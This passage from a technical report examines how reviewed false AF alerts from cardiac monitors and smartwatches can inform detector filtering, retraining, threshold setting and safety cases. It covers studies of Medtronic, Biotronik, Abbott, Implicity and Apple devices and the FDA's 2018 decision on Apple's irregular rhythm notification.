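Reviewed false positives from implants are often strips of a minute or less, and the surrounding ECG no longer exists. A developer who wants to train on 15 minutes of context therefore needs errors from patch or Holter monitors, which keep the whole recording.

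### Filtering flags after detection

Implant manufacturers have increasingly added a second program that filters AF alerts after the implant has sent them. The filter runs on a server, so it can use a neural network too demanding for the implant, and the company can update it without changing the implant. Healio's *AI-based system can flag false positives for AF from implantable loop recorders* (2021) describes an early filter from Cardiologs that removed up to two-thirds of false AF detections. A filter cannot recover AF that the implant missed, and it can analyze only the stored strip.

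Biotronik's SmartECG leaves the strips it rejects visible to the clinician. In the study by Bisignani and colleagues, it wrongly rejected 15 of the 708 true events tested, or 2.1% (2.6% after adjustment for how often each type of event occurs in practice). It wrongly rejected 4.4% of true AF events, but that figure is based on only five errors, so the real rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 10%. The team excluded 198 patients whose ECGs Biotronik had used to train the AF part of the filter, which makes the test more credible. But the first two readers disagreed on 43 of the 500 AF flags, so a few different rulings could change the AF estimate considerably.

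Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI removes AF and pause alerts that it classifies as false, so the clinician does not see them. Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*, write that its developers trained it on more than a million ECGs adjudicated by experts. The company's validation results are much better than those from clinics:

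| Evidence | Recordings or patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Validation on LINQ II monitors | 1,856 flagged AF episodes from 955 patients | Removed 88.2% of false AF alerts, kept 99.2% of true ones |
| Validation on Reveal LINQ monitors | Not stated | Removed 89.5% of false AF alerts, kept 98.2% of true ones |
| Study of both monitors in clinics | 800 patients | Removed 33% of false AF alerts |
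| Four Scottish hospitals | 445 patients | Removed 28.6% of all alerts |

Medtronic's product page *AccuRhythm AI algorithms* gives the Reveal LINQ validation figures. *Optimising implantable loop recorder alerts with artificial intelligence* (Arabia, Calvi and colleagues, 2025) reports the 33% figure. All the false alerts that remained in that study were in patients whose R waves measured under 0.4 millivolts. Software can do little about a signal that small, so placing the implant better may help more than retraining.

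*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports the Scottish figure as a share of all alerts, true and false, so it is not directly comparable with the others. Staff reviewed 4,261 alerts in the year before the filter and 2,509 in the year after, a drop of 41%. The filter removed 1,007 alerts, which explains part of the drop of 1,752. There were also 745 fewer alerts before filtering, for reasons the study does not establish. Of the alerts removed, 887 were for AF. The paper lists these as false, but it describes no independent reading of them and did not follow what happened to the patients. AF episodes longer than an hour and events linked to symptoms bypass the filter, which gives some protection against harmful mistakes.

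Katapadi and colleagues compared alerts that US clinics received from LINQ II monitors, which had the filter, with alerts from other monitors. The LINQ II produced 58.5% fewer alerts that needed no action. However, the monitors also differed in other ways, and the count included repeated alerts for arrhythmias that the clinic already knew about. Medtronic employed two of the authors and paid the publication fee.

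*Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor* compared the Assert-IQ monitor with a stronger reference, Holter recordings, in 135 patients, 39 of whom had AF. Abbott's filter removed 72.6% of false AF episodes and kept every true episode that the monitor had detected.

Implicity's cloud filter works across four manufacturers' monitors, including those that already have a filter. Varma and colleagues tested it on all types of event:

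| | Monitors with the maker's own AI | Monitors without it |
|---|---|---|
| True events kept (sensitivity) | 98.3% | 94.3% |
| False events removed (specificity) | 61.6% | 75.6% |
| PPV before the filter, calculated from Implicity's figures | 52.6% | 43.2% |
| PPV after the filter | 73.9% | 74.4% |

The filter removed fewer false events from monitors with their own AI, perhaps because that AI had already removed the easy ones. *Implicity ILR ECG Analyzer Receives FDA Clearance* (Hodson, 2026) gives the reduction as "up to 76%" and describes the product as a second layer for alerts left by the manufacturers' filters. The 62% reduction for monitors with their own AI is more relevant to that use. In a clinic, the filter would also have to handle indeterminate episodes, which these results exclude.

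Each added filter can remove more true AF alerts. If the first filter keeps 99.2% of them and the second keeps 98.3% of the remainder, 992 of 1,000 true alerts are left after the first and about 975 after the second. This calculation is only illustrative because the 98.3% figure covers every type of event, not just AF. Katapadi and colleagues also warn that too many layers may reduce sensitivity.

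### What can go wrong in retraining

Wrong labels do the most damage among hard negatives, because training gives those recordings extra weight. In the earlier example based on the VITAL-AF readers' accuracy, 11 of the 48 flags they called false were real AF. If a developer used all 48 as hard negatives, 23% of the new examples would train the network to reject AF. The old network would also tend to have scored those mislabeled recordings highly, so a method such as focal loss would give them the most weight. Two independent readers should therefore agree that a flag is false before it is used as a hard negative, and indeterminate recordings should be left out.

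Another common mistake is to split recordings at random between training and testing. Each person's ECG has a recognisable shape, so a network can do well on a test strip because it has seen other strips from the same patient. The problem is worse for false flags because they come from so few people. In the Scottish study, 7% of patients produced more than 90% of the alerts. If one patient has 100 false flags and a developer puts a random 20% of strips in the test set, about 20 of that patient's strips will go there and 80 into training. The retrained network may then stop flagging nearly all of those 20 strips but still raise false flags for patients it wasn't trained on.

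Hard negatives also distort the network's scores. A score is calibrated if, among recordings with a score of 0.80, about 80% show AF. When a developer merely changes the overall share of AF in training, a formula can correct the scores:

correct odds = network's odds × (odds of AF in the clinic ÷ odds of AF in training)

For a network trained on equal numbers of AF and non-AF recordings, a score of 0.80 means the odds of AF are 4 to 1. In a clinic where 10% of recordings show AF, the odds before scoring are 1 to 9, so the corrected odds are 4 to 9 and the probability of AF is 31%.

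That correction does not work for hard negatives, because adding them changes the mix of rhythms within the non-AF group. Suppose one irregular pattern occurs in 100 recordings with AF and 50 with PACs. A calibrated network would score it 0.67. If the developer adds 450 more PAC recordings with the same pattern, AF makes up only 100 of 600, and the score falls to 0.17. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then miss all 100 AF recordings. The developer needs to recalibrate the scores on recordings in their usual proportions before choosing a threshold.

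Poor calibration matters most when a clinic relies on the scores to skip human review. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* tested a network that classifies episodes recorded by pacemakers and defibrillators at a hospital in Saint-Étienne that had not contributed to its training. Trusting every prediction with a probability above 95% would have cut the review workload by 92% without missing any AF or atrial tachycardia. Retraining could make the same cut-off unsafe if it changed how often predictions with a given score were correct.

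Even with perfect labels and calibration, the network may stop detecting AF that resembles the rhythm it has learned to reject. When such AF is uncommon, missing it can have little effect on overall sensitivity, so the problem can go unnoticed.

### A sound procedure

A developer can avoid most of these problems by fixing the order of work in advance:

1. Divide the patients into training, validation and test groups before examining the errors. Keep all of a patient's recordings, including later ones, in the same group. Kontou and colleagues split theirs this way, in proportions of 80%, 10% and 10%.
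2. Have readers who cannot see the detector's output label the test group, including ordinary AF and recordings that the detector did not flag. Then seal it.
3. Take hard negatives only from training patients, and limit how many come from any one person.
4. Compare the possible remedies on the validation group, then recalibrate the chosen version and fix its threshold.
5. Run the old and new versions once on the sealed test group, and report the results for each type of rhythm.

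If the team revises the detector after disappointing test results, the test group has become part of development, so the next version needs to be tested on new patients. A test at another hospital or on another device model would show whether the improvement carries over.

The invented results below are for a detector that the developer has retrained on false flags caused by PACs. They show why the last step needs a breakdown by rhythm.

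| Reference label | Recordings | Flagged by old version | Flagged by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AF | 450 | 441 | 441 |
| AF that resembles frequent PACs | 50 | 45 | 33 |
| Frequent PACs | 300 | 60 | 21 |
| Sinus arrhythmia | 200 | 8 | 15 |
| Noise | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Ordinary sinus rhythm | 2,000 | 12 | 12 |

The new version of the detector reduces false flags from 100 to 68 and raises PPV from 83% to 87%, while overall sensitivity falls from 97% to 95%. However, it finds only 66% of the AF that resembles PACs, down from 90%, and it wrongly flags sinus arrhythmia nearly twice as often. A developer who saw only the totals might miss these problems and release it. The same table should also give patient counts, because one or two patients might account for most of the improvement.

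### The gap between clinic review and a retrained product

Public evidence covers parts of this process, but not the whole path from errors reviewed in clinics to a retrained product that performs better on new patients. BioVAD used reviewed errors to test a rule that Biotronik had already built. Pürerfellner and colleagues revised an algorithm to correct a known fault, but tested it on research recordings. Kontou and colleagues designed AI-HEART to collect clinicians' corrections for later retraining, but collecting corrections does not show that they improve results. A manufacturer may also need regulatory permission before it can release a retrained version.

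AccuRhythm AI comes closest to an example of a detector improved using reviewed errors. Medtronic (2023) reported that its first release removed 74.1% of false AF alerts and its second removed 88.2%, while keeping 99% of true ones. The company had applied the new version to all LINQ II monitors that July. It did not say whether the improvement came from clinic-reviewed errors, more data of other kinds, a different network or a new threshold. Medtronic could answer much of this by running both releases on the same adjudicated episodes and publishing the errors by cause, along with the source of the new training labels.

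## Using reviewed errors to set thresholds

Retraining changes a detector's scores. A developer can also leave the scores alone and change how much evidence is needed to raise a flag. A clinic can sometimes do this for a single patient. The two settings are the operating threshold, which is the score needed for a flag, and the confirmation rule, such as a minimum duration or several detections in a row.

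Boston Scientific's *Nominal Programming Settings*, a guide to the company's LUX-Dx implanted monitor, lists a control of each kind. "AF Response" has five steps from "Least" to "Most" and works much like an operating threshold. "AF Duration" ranges from 2 to 60 minutes, with a default of 4 to 10 minutes depending on why the patient has the monitor.

*Preliminary results from the LUX‐Dx insertable cardiac monitor remote programming and performance* (Stolen, Rosman and colleagues, 2022) describes an 84-year-old man whose monitor repeatedly flagged atrial fibrillation (AF). An electrophysiologist reviewed the episodes and found normal rhythm with premature atrial contractions and sinus arrhythmia. Lowering the monitor's AF Response setting from "More" to "Balanced" reduced the false alerts from one every few days to one a month. The monitor later recorded ten seconds of complete heart block,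 and the man received a pacemaker.

### How prevalence affects PPV

Suppose 100 of 10,000 screening recordings (1%) show AF and 9,900 do not. A detector with 98% sensitivity flags 98 of the 100. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the 9,900, or 99 recordings. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is 98 ÷ (98 + 99), or about 50%.

The general formula follows the same steps:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

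Now suppose the developer raises the threshold, increasing specificity to 99.5% and lowering sensitivity to 95%. The detector finds 95 of the AF recordings and raises about 50 false flags, for a PPV of about 66%. The stricter setting halves the false flags but misses three more AF recordings.

Prevalence has a larger effect than this change of threshold:

| Share of recordings with AF | PPV at 98% sensitivity, 99% specificity | PPV at 95% sensitivity, 99.5% specificity |
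|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 16% |
| 1% | 50% | 66% |
| 10% | 92% | 95% |

The same arithmetic applies when performance is measured by time. According to *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor*, the Assert-IQ implant detected 93.0% of the time that patients spent in AF, with a specificity of 99.3% and a PPV of 97.4%. Those figures imply that AF filled about 22% of the recorded time, which is plausible because all the patients had symptomatic AF that drugs had failed to control. In patients who spent 1% of their time in AF, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 57%.

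Specificity can't be calculated by episode, because nobody can count the "episodes" in which AF did not happen. For this reason, *Accuracy of atrial fibrillation detection by an insertable cardiac monitor* gives sensitivity and PPV by episode but not specificity.

### Weighing false flags against missed AF

The choice of threshold depends on how bad false alerts and missed AF each are. PPV alone is not enough to set it, because a developer can nearly always raise PPV by choosing a threshold that misses more AF.

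Let p be the probability that a recording shows AF. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when:

p > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

If missing AF is 19 times as harmful as a false positive, the detector should flag any recording with more than a 5% probability of AF. If a miss is four times as harmful, the threshold rises to 20%. This rule requires the detector's scores to be calibrated.

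The rule also applies to the choice between the two settings in the screening example. The stricter setting removes 49.5 false flags and three true ones per 10,000 recordings, so it is better only if a missed case is less than 16.5 times as bad as a false flag.

Estimating that ratio is difficult. A false positive takes perhaps half a minute to read if a clinician catches it, but does much more harm if the patient starts an anticoagulant. The harm from a miss depends partly on how long the AF lasted. *A randomized controlled trial of remote monitoring for cardiac implantable loop recorders* notes that nobody knows how much AF a person must have before anticoagulants help. It cites three large trials that found no net benefit from treating device-detected episodes longer than six minutes.

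The ratio also differs between patients. Briosa e Gala and colleagues consider a short duration and high sensitivity reasonable after an unexplained stroke, because finding AF would change the treatment. They suggest that longer durations may suit ordinary care better after an ablation, when the question is how much AF remains. Few clinics seem to make such adjustments. Briosa e Gala and colleagues cite a report that about 99% of the implants on Medtronic's monitoring platform still had their factory settings.

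### Different costs for different rhythms

The simple rule gives every false positive the same weight, even though an AF flag that turns out to be atrial flutter leads the reviewer to a rhythm worth treating, while one caused by sinus arrhythmia only wastes time.

Suppose that flagging sinus arrhythmia costs 1 unit, missing AF costs 10 and missing flutter costs 8. Flagging flutter as AF costs nothing, provided that a clinician reviews it. The two invented recordings below have the same probability of AF:

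| | AF | Flutter | Sinus arrhythmia | Cost of flagging | Cost of not flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording A | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Recording B | 6% | 60% | 34% | 0.34 | 5.40 |

The simple rule would set the cut-off at 1 ÷ 11, or 9%, and flag neither recording. With separate penalties, recording B is clearly worth flagging and recording A is not. A detector can apply separate penalties only if it estimates a probability for each rhythm, which is another reason to give flutter and sinus arrhythmia their own classes.

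A filter with high overall sensitivity can also miss a large share of the less common abnormalities. In *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm* (2024), Crespin, Rosier and colleagues tested an earlier version of Implicity's filter on 879 episodes that implants had classified as abnormal. It removed 215 of 283 false positives and kept 509 of 516 true episodes, a sensitivity of 98.6%. The seven true episodes it removed were all atrial tachycardia (AT) or a non-specific abnormality. If only 35 of the 516 had been of those two kinds, the filter would have missed a fifth of them.

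### What reviewed flags cannot show

Reviewed flags are good evidence about a stricter threshold and almost no evidence about a looser one. In this invented example, a detector flags every recording that scores 0.60 or more, and clinicians have reviewed all 400 flags:

| Score | Recordings | AF | Flutter | Other rhythm or noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90–1.00 | 150 | 141 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 100 | 74 | 4 | 22 |
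| 0.70–0.79 | 80 | 32 | 4 | 44 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 70 | 7 | 5 | 58 |
| 0.50–0.59 | 120 | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| Below 0.50 | 9,480 | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |

Raising the threshold to 0.70 would remove the 70 flags in the fourth row. Because the developer knows the rhythm in each of these recordings, it can calculate that PPV would rise from 64% to 75%, but seven recordings with AF would no longer be flagged.

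Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much it matters to miss flutter. If a miss is six times as bad as a false positive and only AF counts, the seven misses add 42 units of harm and the 63 avoided false positives remove 63, so the developer should raise the threshold. If missing flutter is as bad as missing AF, the 12 misses add 72 units and the avoided false positives remove only 58, so the developer should leave the threshold where it is. In that case, a review form with only "AF" and "not AF" would have led the developer to raise the threshold wrongly, because the flutter alerts would have been counted as false positives.

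Lowering the threshold to 0.50 would add 120 flags, but it is unknown how many of them show AF. The share of AF falls from 94% to 10% down the table, so probably only a few do. However, many recordings of AF with unusually steady intervals might score just below the current threshold. If three of the 120 recordings show AF, PPV would fall to 49% and the lower threshold would hardly justify the extra review. If 30 do, the lower threshold would find 12% more AF.

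The remedy is to review some recordings from just below the threshold. Reading all 120 would take a little over an hour at the 34 seconds per strip that Bisignani and colleagues measured. That is far less work than sampling the whole unflagged group, but it would miss any AF that scores below 0.50.

This option rarely exists for implants, so the Assert-IQ researchers compared the device with a simultaneous Holter recording. The Holter recorded 522 AF episodes of at least two minutes, and the implant detected 99.4% of them.

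Clinic staff also see every false alert and almost none of the misses. *Real-world use of insertable cardiac monitor remote programming* followed 697 patients at 23 European centres for a median of nine months. Staff reprogrammed the implants 401 times, and the vast majority of the changes made detection less sensitive. Many of those changes may have been sensible, since the Japanese Heart Rhythm Society's *Expert Consensus Statement* recommends adjusting alert settings remotely to reduce false positives. But if a change reduces sensitivity too much, the only result staff can see is fewer alerts.

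### Minimum duration: the UK Confirm Rx study

A minimum duration is the simplest confirmation rule. It works because many things mistaken for AF, such as a burst of extra beats, tend to be shorter than the AF that matters most.

Briosa e Gala and colleagues tested how much it helps. They collected every flagged episode lasting at least six minutes from 232 patients who had had a Confirm Rx heart monitor for more than 90 days. About two-thirds of the patients had the monitor because of fainting. One reviewer read all 16,230 ECGs, and a second reader, who read a random 10%, agreed closely with the first (kappa 0.87). For each episode, the reviewer saw a two-minute ECG and a scatterplot of the heart rate. The researchers assumed that these represented the rest of the episode, an assumption that is weakest for the longest episodes.

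| Minimum duration | Flags | True AF | PPV, all flags | PPV, average patient | Patients with true AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 16,230 | 12,171 | 75.0% | 67.0% | 188 |
| 30 minutes | 4,268 | 3,518 | 82.4% | 82.2% | 115 |
| 1 hour | 2,441 | 2,148 | 88.0% | 83.4% | 76 |
| 3 hours | 1,073 | 1,015 | 94.6% | 95.7% | 48 |
| 6 hours | 622 | 605 | 97.3% | 98.3% | 35 |
| 24 hours | 160 | 160 | 100% | 100% | 14 |

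A longer minimum episode duration raises PPV but misses more true AF, as the last column shows. Moving from six minutes to one hour would remove 3,766 false flags and 10,023 true ones, or about 2.7 true flags for every false one. Of the 188 patients with true AF, 112 (60%) would have no flag left. Losing the short episodes may not matter for a patient already known to have AF, but it could mean missing the diagnosis in a patient with an unexplained stroke.

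Two other studies found a smaller loss of true detections. In *Telemonitoring with an implantable loop recorder in outpatient heart failure care*, raising the minimum episode duration from six minutes to 60 cut the number of patients with false detections from 12 to six, and the number with true AF detections only from eight to seven. With only eight patients in the true AF group, the small size of the loss could easily be due to chance.

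Evans, Kamsani and colleagues (2025), in *Moderated Poster Abstracts for the 17th Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society*, reviewed 197 alerts from LINQ II monitors, 55 of them false. They propose a minimum episode duration of 15 minutes, which would have removed 80% of the false alerts and still identified 88% of the patients with AF. The median delay to diagnosis was zero days, but this does not reflect the patients whose AF the rule would have missed. The patient count also leaves out lost episodes. Half of all the alerts lasted eight minutes or less, so the rule would have removed at least 54 true alerts along with the 44 false ones. The 88% is calculated only among patients whose AF the monitor had already flagged, not everyone with AF.

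The causes of the UK false positives show why a longer minimum duration is only a partial remedy. Extra beats caused 51.0% of them, miscounted waves 19.7%, and a combination of faults 26.4%. When the average heart rate was above 100 beats a minute, about half of the flags were false, mainly because the monitor counted T waves as beats. At slower rates, about a fifth were false, mostly because of extra beats. A monitor can count T waves as beats for hours, so a longer minimum duration will not prevent those errors.

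PPV increased with signal strength, from 53.2% when the R wave measured under 0.2 millivolts to 100% when it exceeded 1.2. Women had smaller R waves than men (medians of 0.41 and 0.65 millivolts) and a lower PPV (64.3% compared with 83.8%). A single threshold for everyone would therefore leave women with more false alerts. Poor sensing can also outweigh the effect of AF prevalence on PPV. Patients monitored for suspected AF had a PPV of 44.3%, compared with 81.4% in those who had fainted, and miscounted waves caused 87.5% of the false positives in the suspected-AF group. That group had only 15 patients, so one or two badly placed implants could explain its low PPV.

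False flags had much less effect on AF burden, the share of time a patient spends in AF. The monitors recorded 26,137 hours of AF over 325 patient-years, a burden of 0.92%. After review, 24,404 hours (93.3%) remained, a burden of 0.86%. Most false episodes were short. Episodes of at least three hours made up 76.4% of the time in AF, and nearly all of them were true. For the average patient, though, only 82.9% of the recorded burden was real. The monitor does not correct its total after a clinician rejects an episode.

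Briosa e Gala and colleagues also consider using a one-hour flag to tell patients to restart anticoagulants at once. They estimate that about one patient in ten would restart wrongly, probably for a few days until someone reviewed the trace. The true figure may be slightly higher, since in their table 12% of one-hour flags were false overall and 17% in the average patient.

### Separate durations for AF and atrial tachycardia

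A monitor can check for a sustained fast rate instead of irregularity to catch atrial flutter and atrial tachycardia with a regular pulse, but exercise and fever also raise the heart rate.

Duration helps to distinguish atrial arrhythmias from exercise, because few people exercise for four hours without a break. In a patent application, *Systems And Methods For Atrial Arrhythmia Detection*, Perschbacher and Saha (2018) propose looking for AF over seconds or minutes and flutter over hours. In one version, the device starts timing when the heart rate exceeds a limit in at least eight of ten consecutive windows. It reports flutter if the rate stays above the limit in at least six of every ten windows throughout a set period, which can be four to eight hours.

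Earlier monitors had one duration setting for both AF and AT, according to Richards, Perschbacher and colleagues in *Improved Detection of AT In Vivo*. If a clinic set it to a few minutes to catch short AF, the monitor also flagged AT whenever a patient walked briskly. Switching AT detection off avoided these flags but missed flutter.

The LUX-Dx has separate duration settings for AT and AF, which its developers first tested on a computer using Holter recordings that reviewers had already adjudicated. When AT detection had its own duration instead of sharing one with AF, PPV rose from 10–22% to 95–100%, depending on the other settings. These figures must describe AT flags, because the AF algorithm's PPV ranged from 79.1% to 98.5% in the same test. A clinic that kept a shared setting could therefore expect roughly eight or nine of every ten AT flags to be false.

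The simulation also produced 36 false AF or AT episodes, and the developers could remove 32 of them by changing the settings. That is a best case, because they already knew which episodes were false, while settings in a clinic have to work on future episodes.

Richards and colleagues then followed 40 patients at one hospital for an average of 49 days, with AT durations of two or four hours. Six patients had AT flags but no AF flags. Four had flutter, which an AF detector alone would have missed. The other two had a normal rhythm that stayed fast for hours, so the duration requirement did not exclude it.

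The stricter rule misses short runs of AT and also flutter with a slower pulse. The default on the LUX-Dx is four hours above 110 beats a minute. Stolen and colleagues describe another 84-year-old man, whose monitor recorded five hours of a regular rhythm at 120. His doctors suspected that he was also in flutter at rates below the limit, which the monitor would not have flagged, so they lowered the limit to 70. Later recordings showed persistent flutter at 100 to 110 beats a minute, most of which the original setting would have missed, and the doctors scheduled an ablation.

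### Repeated detection

Another confirmation rule requires several detections. For example, the Apple Watch collects tachograms at least 15 minutes apart and requires five out of six consecutive ones to be irregular.

The rule removes random errors very effectively. Suppose that arm movement makes one tachogram in ten look irregular, independently of the others. After a first irregular reading, a notification requires at least four of the next five to be irregular:

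probability = 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046

Only about one such sequence in 2,200 would end in a notification. For a rhythm that persists, the same formula gives a very different answer. The chances per tachogram in this table are invented:

| Cause of the first irregular tachogram | Chance that each later one is irregular | Chance of a notification |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 10% | 0.05% |
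| Frequent PACs all day | 80% | 74% |
| Continuous AF | 95% | 98% |

Someone who has frequent PACs at noon probably still has them at one o'clock, so each new tachogram repeats the same mistake. Requiring ten irregular readings instead of five would not help much, because the extra readings would measure the same PACs. The remaining false alerts should therefore come mostly from real arrhythmias other than atrial fibrillation. This fits Apple's small test, in which 11 of the 12 people with a false notification had another arrhythmia on their ECG patch. Removing these alerts requires a different kind of evidence, such as the order of the intervals or an ECG. Repetition also fails when noise persists, for example because the strap is always loose.

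Requiring several irregular tachograms can also make the watch miss short episodes of AF. Five tachograms at least 15 minutes apart take at least an hour, so a 40-minute episode can cover no more than three. The watch also skips readings when the wearer moves. Apple describes 226 people who wore an ECG patch for about a week after a first notification. The patch found AF in 94 of them, but only 45 of those 94 received a new notification that matched AF on the patch. The other 49 (52%) had no matching alert, although some may have had AF while they were not wearing the watch.

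## Using reviewed errors in the safety case

Some false alerts will remain however carefully a developer retrains a detector and sets its threshold. A safety case explains why the people responsible consider the remaining risk acceptable. It starts with a claim about a particular use, for example that a watch's AF notification is acceptably safe for adults who have never had an AF diagnosis. It then divides that claim into smaller ones that evidence can support or undermine, such as "a clinician will confirm AF on an ECG before treating it".

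The argument is based on a hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong, whom it could harm and which controls reduce the risk. The risk that remains after these controls, called the residual risk, has to be weighed against the tool's benefits in the safety case.

If reviewers record only "AF" or "not AF", the log can have only one entry for false positives. Once reviewers record what caused each false positive, the developer can match each control to the errors it can prevent and estimate how many will remain.

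### Sinus arrhythmia, atrial tachycardia and noise in a hazard log

The table below is a fragment of such a log.

| | Sinus arrhythmia | Atrial tachycardia (AT) | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the false flag | Breathing varies the intervals | The atrioventricular node conducts an organised rhythm irregularly | Movement or poor contact corrupts the intervals |
| Possible harm | Worry and tests for a healthy, often young person | Anticoagulants the patient may not need, or a delay in treating AT | Repeat tests, and tired readers who dismiss real AF |
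| Main control | A search for P waves on an ECG | A reader who names the rhythm, using 12 leads if possible | A signal-quality check |
| Evidence needed | False-flag rate in people with marked sinus arrhythmia | False-flag rate in AT, and readers' agreement on AT | False-flag rate during movement, and the share of recordings rejected |
| Residual risk | Traces too poor to show P waves | AT with hidden P waves | Noise that passes the check |

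Little of this evidence is public, even for a widely used product. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Apple to offer its irregular rhythm notification without a prescription. The agency's decision summary, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, lists a deep-breathing test for sinus arrhythmia and tests of movement and weak signals, including 44 people riding in a car and 143 tested for hand tremor. It gives no false-positive rate for any of these tests, so outsiders cannot tell how well the notification performed with sinus arrhythmia or noise. For AT, Apple has published only the 7.7% error rate of its separate ECG app.

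AT also needs a second entry in the log, because a reviewer who marks "not AF" and moves on may leave a patient with AT without follow-up. The control is a review form with a box for AT and a rule about whom to refer, since a better detector would not prevent this harm.

Separate entries also show where a control would do the most good. Suppose that a clinic receives 440 false flags in a year from these three causes, each from a different patient. All the numbers are invented:

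| Cause | False flags | Readers accept as AF | Accepted cases that start anticoagulants | Patients treated needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus arrhythmia | 100 | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| AT | 40 | 50% | 60% | 12 |
| Noise | 300 | 5% | 30% | 4.5 |

Atrial tachycardia (AT) causes 9% of the false flags but 71% of the unnecessary treatment, because readers often mistake it for AF and patients with AT tend to be older. Halving the number of false flags caused by noise would save the most reading time and spare about two patients unnecessary treatment. A second reader who caught half of the AT flags wrongly accepted as AF would spare six.

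### Harm from a false diagnosis

Researchers have measured how false labels lead to needless treatment in practice, but only for all causes of false labels combined. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reread 2,298 ECGs that software had labelled AF and followed up the errors in the patients' records. Lindow and colleagues did the same in Swedish primary care and included false reports of flutter.

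| | Bogun and colleagues | Lindow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a false label | 382 | 89 |
| Doctor did not correct it | 92 (24%) | 36 of the 77 with a recorded reading (47%) |
| Inappropriate drugs | 39 (10%), including anticoagulants and rhythm drugs | 12 (13%) started anticoagulants |
| Further tests | 90 patients (24%) | 9 referrals for heart tests |

When doctors accepted the mistaken AF reading, between a third and two-fifths of patients received inappropriate drugs. The wrong diagnosis could also persist, as in the study by Bogun and colleagues, where 43 patients had a final diagnosis of intermittent AF based on the misread ECG.

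None of the 12 Swedish patients had a major bleed on record, but that is weak evidence of safety. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 person-years on anticoagulants. If all 12 had taken the drugs for a year, the expected number of major bleeds would have been about 0.3 to 0.5, with a 60–70% chance of none.

These studies also test the control that most manufacturers rely on, which is a clinician checking the result. How well this works depends heavily on who the clinician is. The Swedish primary care doctors missed nearly half of the errors, but a cardiologist corrected the error in all nine cases where they consulted one. In an older experiment with simulated cases, described by Lindow and colleagues, only 24% of physicians corrected one wrong computer reading and 10% corrected another. A safety case that lists "clinician review" as a control should therefore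 specify the reader's training and give an error rate for readers with that training.

A second check can catch a wrong diagnosis. Five of the 12 patients who wrongly started anticoagulants later got the right diagnosis, either at follow-up or from the regional service that supervises these drugs. Lindow and colleagues suggest that the service should reread every ECG. *Handheld ECG Tracking of in-hOspital Atrial Fibrillation (HECTO-AF)*, a randomised trial of screening in hospital, required two senior cardiologists to confirm each suspected case. Few clinics could do that for every flag, but it may be reasonable before a patient starts long-term treatment.

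An irregular-rhythm notification can cause harm that clinician review cannot prevent, because the wearer sees it first. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* describes a US study that gave Apple Watches to 6,765 adults. Of 76 people questioned after receiving a notification, 32 (42%) said it had made them anxious. Of the 59 who then sent in at least one watch ECG, 52 were in sinus rhythm and three were in AF. Some of the 52 may have had AF that had stopped, so the study does not show how much of the anxiety came from false alerts. *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* (Tran, Filippaios and colleagues, 2023) found that false alerts were associated with lower perceived physical well-being and less confidence in managing chronic symptoms, although this does not prove that the alerts were the cause. Possible controls are a more accurate detector and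 more carefully worded notifications.

### The FDA's decision on Apple's notification

Apple's main evidence came from a sub-study of the Apple Heart Study. Everyone in it had already received one notification and was wearing an ECG patch for up to a week. The sub-study produced four figures that are easy to confuse:

| What Apple measured | Result | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Single irregular tachograms that matched AF on the patch | 66.6% | Main test |
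| New notifications that matched AF on the patch | 45 of 57 (78.9%) | Secondary, no preset goal |
| New notifications that matched AF or another clinically relevant arrhythmia | 56 of 57 (98.2%) | Additional analysis |
| People with AF at any time on the patch | 94 of 226 (41.6%) | Added after the results were in |

The main test, which assessed single tachograms, missed its goal. One copy of the protocol in the partly redacted decision file (FDA, 2018) gives that goal as a positive predictive value (PPV) of at least 70%. Apple needed the lower confidence limit to exceed 70%, but even the estimate was below 70%.

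Notifications had a higher PPV than single tachograms, as expected, because a notification requires five irregular readings out of six. The estimate of 78.9% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 66.1% to 88.6%. It is also probably higher than the PPV of a first notification, because people who have already had one notification are more likely to have AF than other wearers. Apple did not analyse the tachograms behind the first notifications because nobody was wearing a patch at the time.

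In its published benefit-risk assessment, the agency relied on the lowest of the four figures. According to the decision summary on Innolitics, the watch can identify people worth testing further because 41.6% of those who receive a notification will then have AF on a week-long patch. The main risk from a false positive is unnecessary medical procedures. The controls include instructions that tell users to get an ECG before any diagnosis.

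This reasoning does not count arrhythmias other than AF and flutter as either a benefit or a risk, and the summary omits the 98.2% figure. Apple's protocol counted flutter as AF on the grounds that doctors treat the two the same way. FDA redacted its internal benefit-risk assessments, so it is impossible to tell whether staff gave the other rhythms any weight.

The file shows that FDA staff disagreed about the evidence as a whole. The lead reviewer wrote that the sub-study had "extensive statistical concerns" and that Apple could instead submit the full study, due to finish in early 2019. The reviewer wanted to give Apple time to respond, but had instructions to recommend either granting or declining the request, and concluded that FDA could not yet grant it. A management review then called some of Apple's software documentation "not ideal" but found that Apple had adequately addressed the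 remaining problems, and recommended approval. FDA granted the request on 11 September 2018, 33 days after receiving it.

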